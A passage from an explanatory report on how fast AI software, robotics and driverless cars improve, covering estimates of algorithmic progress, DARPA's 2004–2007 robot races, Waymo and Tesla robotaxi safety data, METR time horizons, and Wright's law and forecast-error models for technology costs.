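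That estimate assumes that all developers had equally good software at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

A newer method starts from a single score for general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale and assumed that

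capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the capability gained from more computing with the same software, and *b* is the quality of the software. To estimate *k*, they used three families of LLaMA models, which Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods. They found an average *k* of 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing the two gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the computing needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year.

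The value of *k* was estimated from only twelve models, four in each family, and the estimated gain from software is very sensitive to it. LLaMA 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and a gain of a factor of 4 a year. LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and a factor of 20, because a lower *k* means that more computing helps less, so software must explain more of the progress. With the uncertainty within each family included, the estimates range from a factor of 1 a year, which would mean no improvement in software, to a factor of 50.

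The highest well-known estimate is for catch-up, meaning how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far, and fitted a line to the fall in that minimum from 2023 to 2025. The estimated compute needed fell 16-fold a year for the median level, and about 60-fold a year in an average that uses Scher's own weights.

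The average is less trustworthy than the median because a few levels dominate it. At one level the estimated gain was almost 30,000 times a year. The trend line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the computing, a difference too large to be a week's progress. In a discussion below the full post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic attributed the high estimate to Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1 model. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

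### Why the estimates disagree

Developers should be able to match an existing model faster than the frontier advances, because they can learn from the model they are trying to match. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance and took 3 percent of the computing to train. The 3 percent excludes the computing used to train the original, which a company still has to count if it wants to build a model better than any that exists rather than copy one.

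The estimates also cover different stages of training. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from post-training, in which a model practises tasks and learns to reason at length before it answers. Scher's estimate includes post-training, but Ho's covers only pre-training. A reasoning model also does more computing for every answer, so some of the computing apparently saved in training is done later, when the model is used.

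Developers have also changed what they train for. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on the tests that researchers use, though Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure internet forums. The improvement is still real, since people care more about code than about old forum posts, but it would look smaller on a test that nobody had prepared for.

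A recent experiment supports Millidge, at least for small models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested old and new training methods on old and new collections of text, much as the SAT team had tested solvers on different computers. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying those gains gives 44, but the newest method with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 combination. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, doubling every 18 months.

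### Gains that appear only at large scale

Language models have changed less since 2019 than a gain of several times a year would suggest. To look for the inventions that could explain such a gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time. Most of these improvements had each reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, all the tested changes gave a gain of 7.9 times compared with the best design from before 2017, while the 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

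They found most of the rest by varying the amount of computing. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Nearly all later ones are Transformers, which compare all the words in a passage with one another. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a higher accuracy.

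The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates as they get more computing. If the avoidable error falls in proportion to *C*^(−α) for the old design and *C*^(−β) for the new one, where *C* is the training compute, then

gain ∝ *C*^(1 − α/β)

The new design saves the same share of computing at every scale if the exponents are equal, but its gain grows with *C* if β is larger, as it was for the Transformer. The advantage of the fast Fourier transform likewise grows with the size of the problem.

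Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the scale of a typical notable model of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The first two produced 88 percent of the gain, measured in doublings. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small training run by current standards, software improved only about 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain under Moore's law.

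A measured growth rate depends on the model one starts from. The efficiency of the latest Transformers grew by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, doubling every 17 months, but stayed at about twice that of a plain Transformer. The 63 percent came from training compute, which grew about fourfold a year for notable models and made an existing invention, the Transformer, more valuable.

The main weakness of the 2023 estimate is that it extrapolates from experiments whose largest LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to models that used about 10²², a hundred thousand times as much. LSTMs might also do better with the years of tuning that Transformers have had. But earlier experiments with speech also found that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do, so the existence of this advantage is more certain than its size. The table compares the estimates for language models.

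| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, up to 2025 | 6 times | 4.6 months |
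| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

Forecasters often multiply the rate of software improvement by the growth in computing to get the growth in "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10 times a year. This is valid only if algorithms would still improve threefold a year without the growth in hardware and spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that they would not, and describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, software progress would stop soon after computing stopped growing.

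Software progress probably doesn't depend on scale to that extent. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data and post-training can explain this more easily than scale can. Ho's best guess, with everything included, is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. But a forecast of slower growth in computing power should usually also assume slower software progress.

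### Robots

None of these measurements involved robots. Robotics has no long record like the one for ImageNet, partly because a program written for one robot arm rarely runs on another. Recent studies measure how robots improve with more data, not how much less data or computing they need each year.

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple jobs such as pouring water and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects rose roughly as a power law with the number of different rooms and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. Four people could collect enough varied data in an afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 percent of the time at one job in a new place. At that rate, a chore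 made up of ten such steps would succeed about 35 percent of the time.

Generalist AI reported a similar pattern at a much larger scale in November 2025. It trained its GEN-0 models on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling, and their error in predicting the next movement fell along a power law as the data grew. Small models stopped benefiting from more data while larger ones kept improving, so some gains in robot learning may also appear only at scale. But these are the company's own results, and predicting the next movement more accurately doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete its task.

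Data is harder to scale for robots than for language models. Language models started with text that people had already written, but an hour of robot demonstration takes a person an hour to record, however fast the chips are. Generalist AI said it was adding 10,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 250 people. At that rate its collection doubles in about six months, but the next doubling takes a year and the one after that two years, unless the company keeps hiring.

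Robots could gain more from software that reduces the computing needed to run trained models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate that the efficiency of running language models improves about threefold a year, apart from better hardware, and attributes most of this to distillation. At that rate, efficiency would improve 243-fold in five years, while computing per watt, which otherwise limits a battery-powered robot, would improve about fivefold. The estimate covers few models and a short period, and nobody has shown that it applies to controlling a body. Some newer small models also make up for their size by reasoning for longer. Scher compared two Qwen models released about seven months apart. The newer one was better and had taken a tenth of the computing to train, but it cost more to use because its answers were much longer. Longer reasoning may be acceptable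 to a person waiting for an answer, but it could be too slow for a robot that has less than a second to catch a glass it has knocked over.

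## Driverless vehicles from the desert races of 2004 and 2005 to the robotaxis of 2026

A driverless car needs fast chips, good sensors and capable software together, so it tests the forecasts of 2005 more directly than any one of these alone. Early progress was very quick. In March 2004 the best robot in a desert race held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, covered 7.3 miles. Nineteen months later five robots finished a 132-mile course in the same desert. But Waymo, Google's sister company and the leader in the field, opened its first driverless taxi service to the public only in 2020. By the autumn of 2026 it offered driverless rides to the public in about fifteen American cities.

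### The same desert, nineteen months apart

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle first crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert within ten hours, with no human help. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) recount in *Stanley* that 107 teams registered and 15 raced. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest before it got stuck on an embankment. DARPA doubled the prize for the second race, in October 2005, and this time 195 teams registered and 23 raced. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg converted by a Stanford University team, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, averaging 19 miles an hour.

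The farthest distance any vehicle drove grew 18-fold in the nineteen months between the two races, doubling every four and a half months. Over the same period, Moore's law gives a 1.7-fold increase if the doubling time is two years, and only a threefold increase if it is one year. The true gain in distance was probably larger, because the vehicles that finished in 2005 might have gone farther on a longer course.

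The two races come close to a natural experiment because the hardware hardly changed between them. Stanley's computers used 1.6-gigahertz Pentium M processors, and Intel had been selling Pentium M chips of that speed since March 2003, a year before the first race. Stanley's laser scanners were also an established product. Sandstorm, rebuilt and running new software, came second in 2005.

The comparison between the 2004 and 2005 races is imperfect. One run per robot is a noisy measure, more people were working on the problem in 2005, and they knew from the first race what to expect. But luck can't explain much of the gain, since all but one of the 23 vehicles in the second race got further than 7.3 miles, the longest distance in the first.

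The Stanford team's test records are better evidence than the race distances. In December 2004, Stanley drove about 1 mile on average before a person had to take over. By July 2005 it averaged 20 miles, so the distance had doubled about every seven weeks. Stanley drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure. Most of the failures the team fixed were software faults.

Faster computers would still have been useful. Stanley's route planner considered only how far to shift sideways and how abruptly, because a search over more variables would have been too slow to run ten times a second. But the team had computing power to spare. Of the six computers in the boot, three ran the race software, one recorded data and two were idle.

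### How Stanley found the road

DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could handle the whole course, so the Stanford team decided to treat the race as a software problem. Two hours before the start, DARPA also gave every team a list of 2,935 points along the route, so the robots only had to stay on the road and avoid obstacles. Stanley, the Stanford robot, did this at up to 38 miles an hour.

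Five laser scanners on the roof pointed forwards and down at different angles. Each measured a single line across the ground, and the software built a map from these lines as the car moved. If two nearby points differed in height by more than about 15 centimetres, the map showed an obstacle.

At first this worked badly, because the software never had an exact measurement of the car's tilt. An error of half a degree shifts a point 20 metres away by 17 centimetres, enough for the software to detect an obstacle that isn't there. In the team's test data, the program marked 12.6 percent of the drivable ground as blocked. Instruments that measure tilt accurately enough to prevent this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

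The team solved the problem with the same lasers and computers. It noticed that the errors grew with the time between two laser readings, so it rewrote the program to allow for more error between readings further apart in time. It then had a person drive over clear ground, labelled that ground as drivable, and let the program adjust its own settings until its map matched the labels. The share of drivable ground wrongly marked as blocked fell 6,300-fold to 0.002 percent, an improvement equal to about 25 years of Moore's law.

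Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles reliably only up to about 22 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for loose ground, needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and 24 metres from 35. The team estimated that Stanley had to reach 35 miles an hour to finish in time, so it needed to detect obstacles farther away than its lasers could.

It used a colour camera for this, in four steps:

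1. The software picked a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had found to be clear.
2. It found the same patch in the camera image and recorded its colours.
3. It looked for similar colours further away and marked those areas as drivable too, provided that they connected to the patch.
4. It repeated this with every new image, gradually forgetting old colours.

The lasers thus gave the camera a constant stream of labelled examples, and nobody had to describe in advance what a road looks like. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass, the program adapted in less than a second. The camera's view often reached 70 metres.

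The method also made mistakes. When Stanley was on pavement, it mistook grass that was safe to drive on for an obstacle because the grass was a different colour. The team therefore used the camera only to control speed. When the camera couldn't find 40 metres of clear road, Stanley slowed to 25 miles an hour, which was slow enough to rely on the lasers alone. Without the camera, Thrun and colleagues calculated, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm.

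### The 2007 city race

The desert course had no traffic, and DARPA paused slower robots so that faster ones could pass them. DARPA held its third race in November 2007 at a closed air base in California, where the robots had six hours to cover about 60 miles while obeying traffic rules, taking turns at junctions and merging with cars driven by people. Eleven vehicles started and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, and Stanford's robot came second. The robots from MIT and Cornell collided with each other at low speed.

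Other vehicles made the problem harder because a robot now had to predict what they would do. Most of the finishers used Velodyne's new 64-beam lidar, which shows cars on all sides at once. Boss also carried ten dual-core processors. Together, its cores completed about nine times as many cycles per second as the three computers that drove Stanley, mostly because Boss had more cores. In AI training, too, spending has raised computing power faster than better chips have.

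The race still left out much of what makes city driving difficult, including pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and DARPA supplied a map of the roads and stop lines. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 started its own project, which later became Waymo.

### Forecasts and results

In October 2000, before any of these races, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA organized the races partly to help reach it. The goal was lenient, because its wording, "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", would have included a tank driven by radio. The table compares this goal and some company forecasts with what happened.

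| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2000: a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Thousands of small remote-controlled robots, mostly for bomb disposal, but no unmanned fighting vehicles in regular service |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: self-driving cars available to ordinary people within five years | 2017 | Selected residents of Phoenix rode with a safety driver; driverless rides for the public came in 2020 |
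| Ford, 2016: robotaxis without a steering wheel | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None until June 2025, when a small service opened in Austin with safety monitors |
| Musk, 2025: robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Still only in Austin, apart from a service with human drivers near San Francisco |

The last result comes from Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Brin's forecast has been the most accurate, though it was about three years too early and right about only one city.

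Musk's 2019 forecast came closest to arguing that hardware determines when cars become driverless. Tesla had just begun fitting a new computer to its cars, and he said they now had all the hardware they needed and would become driverless through software updates. In January 2025 he conceded that cars with that computer would need a newer one. As more computing power became available, Moravec had likewise raised his estimate of how much a household robot would need.

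### What robotaxis do in late 2026

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions, with nobody ready to take over. No vehicle has yet reached Level 5, which has no such conditions. Waymo took four years to open in its first four cities, Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It then expanded faster, and by the autumn of 2026 it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities and had just opened in Las Vegas, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

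Bloomberg estimated that over half the fleet was in the San Francisco area (more than 1,200 cars) and Los Angeles (more than 900), according to *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). The areas listed add up to roughly 4,000 square kilometres. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo added that area, about 650 square kilometres, within a week in late October. The total is about 0.05 percent of the country's land, but a far larger share of its people live there.

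In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Growing from 4,000 to 20,000 cars in 14 months would mean doubling the fleet every six months. The 2026 target looks doubtful, because Waymo would have to add as many cars in ten weeks as it had put on the road in its whole history.

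Other companies run driverless cars too. Baidu, the largest operator in China, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo gave about 357,000 a week in California alone in September 2026.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 50 million at the end of 2024. How reliable they are depends on what counts as a failure.

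| Event | Waymo, average distance between events | Human drivers in the same areas |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff help a stopped car (California, third quarter of 2026) | 206 miles | Not applicable |
| Any collision, however slight (same) | 166,000 miles | Unknown |
| Crash that people would normally report to the police (2021–2024) | 780,000 miles | 246,000 miles |
| Crash with any injury (to June 2026) | 1.5 million miles | 265,000 miles |
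| Crash with a serious injury or death (to June 2026) | About 90 million miles | 4.8 million miles |

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures in the top two rows, which Waymo must report to the California regulator. The rates of police-reportable crashes come from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, as reported by Smart Cities Dive. The injury figures are Waymo's own.

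Comparing how often Waymo's cars and Stanley needed human help would be misleading, because they failed in different ways. By the Stanford team's standard, a Waymo car in California needs help every 206 miles, which is no better than Stanley managed in its last tests. But when Stanley failed, a person had to grab the controls to prevent an accident. When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, the car usually stops and requests help. Waymo made driverless service possible partly by making its cars' failures safe, so it didn't first have to eliminate them.

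But remote help costs money. Driverless cars in California needed it 161,824 times in three months, or a little less than once per car per day. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. If that rate doesn't fall, a fleet five times as large will need about five times as many helpers.

### How good the safety evidence is

Waymo reports that its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than the average human driver, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and leaves out freeways.

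Two features of the injury comparison favour Waymo. First, the company assumes that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes, and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, its cars still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Second, many of its cars are empty. According to Hubbard, they had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of their miles in California in the third quarter. This favours Waymo because a car with a human driver always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. Empty cars have much less effect on the number of crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle, and Waymo has 82 percent fewer of those as well.

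*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent study by IIHS. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher. The study relies on Waymo for its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate rates for the others.

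Tesla's record is much harder to judge. Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles, with a safety monitor in every car. He compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, but Tesla's total includes minor incidents that most drivers would never report. Waymo's rate of one collision of any kind every 166,000 miles is a fairer comparison, and Tesla's rate is still about three times as high.

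In July 2026 Tesla said that its cars had driven over 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That proves very little, because a human driver who averages one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles would have almost an even chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. Tesla also decides which incidents count as notable. Its two-seat Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but we can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles it drove.

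### Onboard computers, 2005 to 2025

The table compares the computers that drove Stanley and Boss with later car computers. Cycles are totals across all processor cores. The arithmetic column gives theoretical peaks, using 32-bit numbers for Stanley and Boss and 8-bit numbers for the rest.

| Computer | Processor cycles per second | Peak arithmetic operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley, three race computers, 2005 | 5 billion | 20 billion |
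| Boss, 2007 | 43 billion | 350 billion |
| Tesla's car computer, 2019 | 53 billion | 144 trillion |
| Nvidia Orin, 2022 | 26 billion | 254 trillion |
| Nvidia Thor, 2025 | 36 billion | 1,000 trillion |

The peak arithmetic speed of driverless cars' computers grew about 50,000-fold in twenty years, doubling every 15 months. As with data centre chips, much of this growth came from using shorter numbers and special circuits for neural networks. The processor cycles available to ordinary programs grew only about sevenfold. Boss had more of these cycles in 2007 than Nvidia's car computers have today, though a modern core does more in each cycle.

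In the twenty years after 2005, car computers became much faster mainly at running neural networks, which became the standard way to recognize objects on the road only after 2012. The added speed would have helped a bigger version of Stanley's hand-written software much less. Growth in computing power also does not translate into growth in reliability. Tesla has sent its cars many new versions of its driving software without changing the computer, so any improvement between those versions came from the software and the training behind it.

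### Progress in driving compared with progress in software

METR, a research organization that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, has made one of the few attempts to put driving and other skills on the same scale. It uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares Tesla's driver assistance software with AI models that write code, answer science questions and solve mathematics problems.

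For most of the skills, METR fitted a curve to models' scores on tests with tasks of different lengths. For driving it started from the average distance between disengagements, the moments when a driver takes over from the software. Suppose that distance is 200 miles. METR assumes equal distances in cities, at 30 miles an hour, and on highways, at 60, so these 200 miles take 5 hours. If failures are equally likely at every moment, the chance of driving for a time *t* without one is

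*P* = e^(−*t*/*M*)

where *M* is the average time between failures. *P* is 50 percent when *t* = *M* × ln 2, so the horizon is 5 × 0.69, or about 3.5 hours.

Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than AI models' horizons in coding, science and mathematics, which doubled every 2 to 6 months. Their horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for those three subjects, but grew about as fast.

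The driving data are weak. They come from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that collects volunteers' reports from surveys and tracking apps. Drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work, and a cautious driver may take over when nothing is wrong. METR thinks the bigger problem is that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish comparable figures. The 20 months therefore describe one company's product for private cars, and driverless technology as a whole may have improved faster or slower.

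METR's later figures show even faster growth for software. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May 2026 the best model it had measured, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considered measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

More recent evidence on Tesla is also disputed. Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of the company, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's cars drove fewer miles per collision in 2026 than before. But the newsletter also reports that city driving, which is harder, rose from 36 to 42 percent of the miles in less than a year. METR weights city and highway miles equally, which removes the effect of this shift.

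Some of the gap between driving and software comes from the tests. METR points out that most test tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on similar ones. Scoring a drive through a snowstorm costs more. People also accept more failures from software tools than from cars. A programmer can use a tool that fails half the time by checking its work and trying again, but a passenger can't. If the failure rate is constant, a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time reaches 99.99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 8 seconds. AI models may not fail at a constant rate, but a 50 percent horizon is clearly a poor guide to when a machine can work without supervision.

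### From a thousand miles to a million

If a car drives 1,000 miles between failures and its makers want it to drive 1,000,000, they need a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. The total time depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Rate of improvement | Doubling time | Time from 1,000 to 1,000,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley, December 2004 to July 2005 | 7 weeks | 16 months |
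| Software tasks at a mid-range rate | 4 months | 3 years and 4 months |
| Tesla's driver assistance | 20 months | Nearly 17 years |
| Moore's law | 24 months | 20 years |

Human drivers travel roughly 250,000 miles between police-reportable crashes. Even reaching that distance would take eight doublings, or about 13 years at Tesla's rate. A forecaster who extended the Stanford team's rate from 2005 would have expected eight doublings to take about 13 months.

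Progress is much faster at first because common problems are easy to find, but it soon slows. Suppose a new driving system has one common fault, ten uncommon ones and a hundred rare ones, and engineers can fix a fault only after they have seen it happen.

| Faults | Each one occurs every | Average distance between failures before engineers fix this group | Driving needed to see the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
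| 1 common | 1,000 miles | 900 miles | 1,000 miles |
| 10 uncommon | 100,000 miles | 9,100 miles | 290,000 miles |
| 100 rare | 10 million miles | 100,000 miles | 52 million miles |

Each roughly tenfold gain in reliability takes about 200 times as much driving as the one before. A company that doubled its total driving every year would double its cars' reliability only about every 2.3 years.

Stanley had driven about 1,200 miles by itself when its development ended, enough to deal with only the most common faults. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate they would cover 52 million miles in three months. A large fleet encounters rare events that no test team would see. This advantage comes from money and customers and has little to do with chip speed.

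The example is too pessimistic in one way, because simulators can create rare situations on demand, and a neural network that has learned to handle one unusual obstacle may cope with others like it. It is too optimistic in another, because a correction can introduce new faults, and roads keep changing. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data* (2026). It resumed at the end of July.

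### Proving that a car is safe

A reliable car is also hard to recognize as one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety on the road. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has had no deaths at all, the distance needed to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher is

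miles = −ln(0.05) / rate

which is 3.0 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. To measure the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would need about 96 deaths to count. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before they sold rides, and that regulators would also need other methods. Waymo has collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the distance in the first calculation, but that calculation allows no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in Arizona and fell, and another car then hit and killed him. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. With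 one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in the spring of 2027 if no one else died.

The evidence is already strong for less extreme outcomes. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. However, this record combines many versions of the software, and the newest version has always driven the fewest miles. For each update to pass Kalra and Paddock's simplest test on its own, a fleet the size of Waymo's would have to drive for well over a year without a death before every release.

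## How well exponential forecasts have done across many technologies

Researchers have tested exponential forecasts on dozens of products, from transistors to beer. According to the best-tested formula, a forecast of computer hardware costs about twenty years ahead will typically be wrong by a factor of four to ten. Hardware would then reach a given cost three to five years earlier or later than forecast, which is a small error over such a long period. But the formula covers one quantity at a time and assumes that the trend continues, while an autonomous machine needs several things to improve at once.

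### Moore's law against Wright's law

In these tests "Moore's law" has a looser meaning than transistor counts: the cost of a product falls exponentially with time. The rival rule comes from Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936, from data on aeroplanes, that cost falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. As formulas, the two are

time trend: cost = *B* × e^(−*μt*)

Wright's law: cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

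where *t* is time, *x* is cumulative production, and the other letters are constants fitted to each product. Wright's law suggests that makers learn by making things. The time trend implies that progress arrives with the calendar, however much anyone makes.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data up to some past year and checking its predictions against later data. They dropped one law because it predicted badly despite fitting the past well, and analysed 37,745 forecast errors from the other five. Wright's law predicted best, with the time trend close behind. On the pooled data, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

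Wright's law had an advantage in this test. It predicts the cost at a given level of production, and the test used the true production figures for future years, which a forecaster in 2005 would have had to guess.

The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a rate *g* and cost falls at a rate *μ*, Wright's law becomes an exponential trend over time, and its exponent *w* equals *μ*/*g*. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked this on 51 products. For transistors, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.50 a year and that of cumulative production rose by 0.58, which gives a predicted *w* of 0.86. The measured value was 0.85, which means that cost fell by about 45 percent with each doubling of cumulative production.

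Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose chip makers produced the same number of transistors every year from now on. After ten years, cumulative production would be about seven times as large, and Wright's law predicts that a transistor would cost a fifth as much as it does now, while the time trend predicts a 145th. If Wright's law is right, the price of AI chips would also fall more slowly once spending on them stopped growing, and training compute would grow more slowly than a constant budget and the recent price trend imply.

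Existing data can't show which law is right, because production stopped growing for only a few products in the database. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of the Second World War, when governments increased production for reasons unrelated to cost. The study found that extra demand lowered prices, but that an overall exponential trend predicted them about as well as Wright's law.

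### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a time trend should be at each distance into the future. Their model has four steps:

1. Each year the natural logarithm of the cost falls by a constant amount, the drift, plus or minus a random shock. The typical size of the shocks is *K*, the yearly noise.
2. Shocks add up, because a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. After *t* years their total has a variance of *K*² × *t*.
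3. The forecaster doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it from *m* yearly changes. Any mistake repeats every year, which adds a variance of *K*² × *t*²/*m*.
4. The total is

error variance ≈ *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Random shocks cause most of the error in forecasts that span less time than the period covered by their data, while error in the estimated drift causes most of it in longer forecasts.

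Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They estimated each trend from only six years of data and forecast up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

The explanation they tested is autocorrelation: a year in which the cost falls unusually fast tends to precede another such year. Shocks then cancel out less often than independent ones would. If *θ* measures how much of one year's shock carries over into the next, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

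(1 + *θ*)² / (1 + *θ*²)

A *θ* of 0.63 matched the observed errors and gives a factor of 1.9. When Farmer and Lafond estimated *θ* separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, which gives a factor of 1.5. Short records make those estimates unreliable, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the drift itself sometimes changes, and the higher *θ* partly makes up for that.

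### A forecast from 2005 to 2026

Suppose a forecaster in 2005 has 30 years of data on the cost of computing, and wants to predict the cost in 2026. Assume a yearly noise of 0.3 and a drift of 0.4, which halves the cost every 21 months. The error variance is

0.3² × (21 + 21²/30) = 0.09 × 35.7 = 3.2

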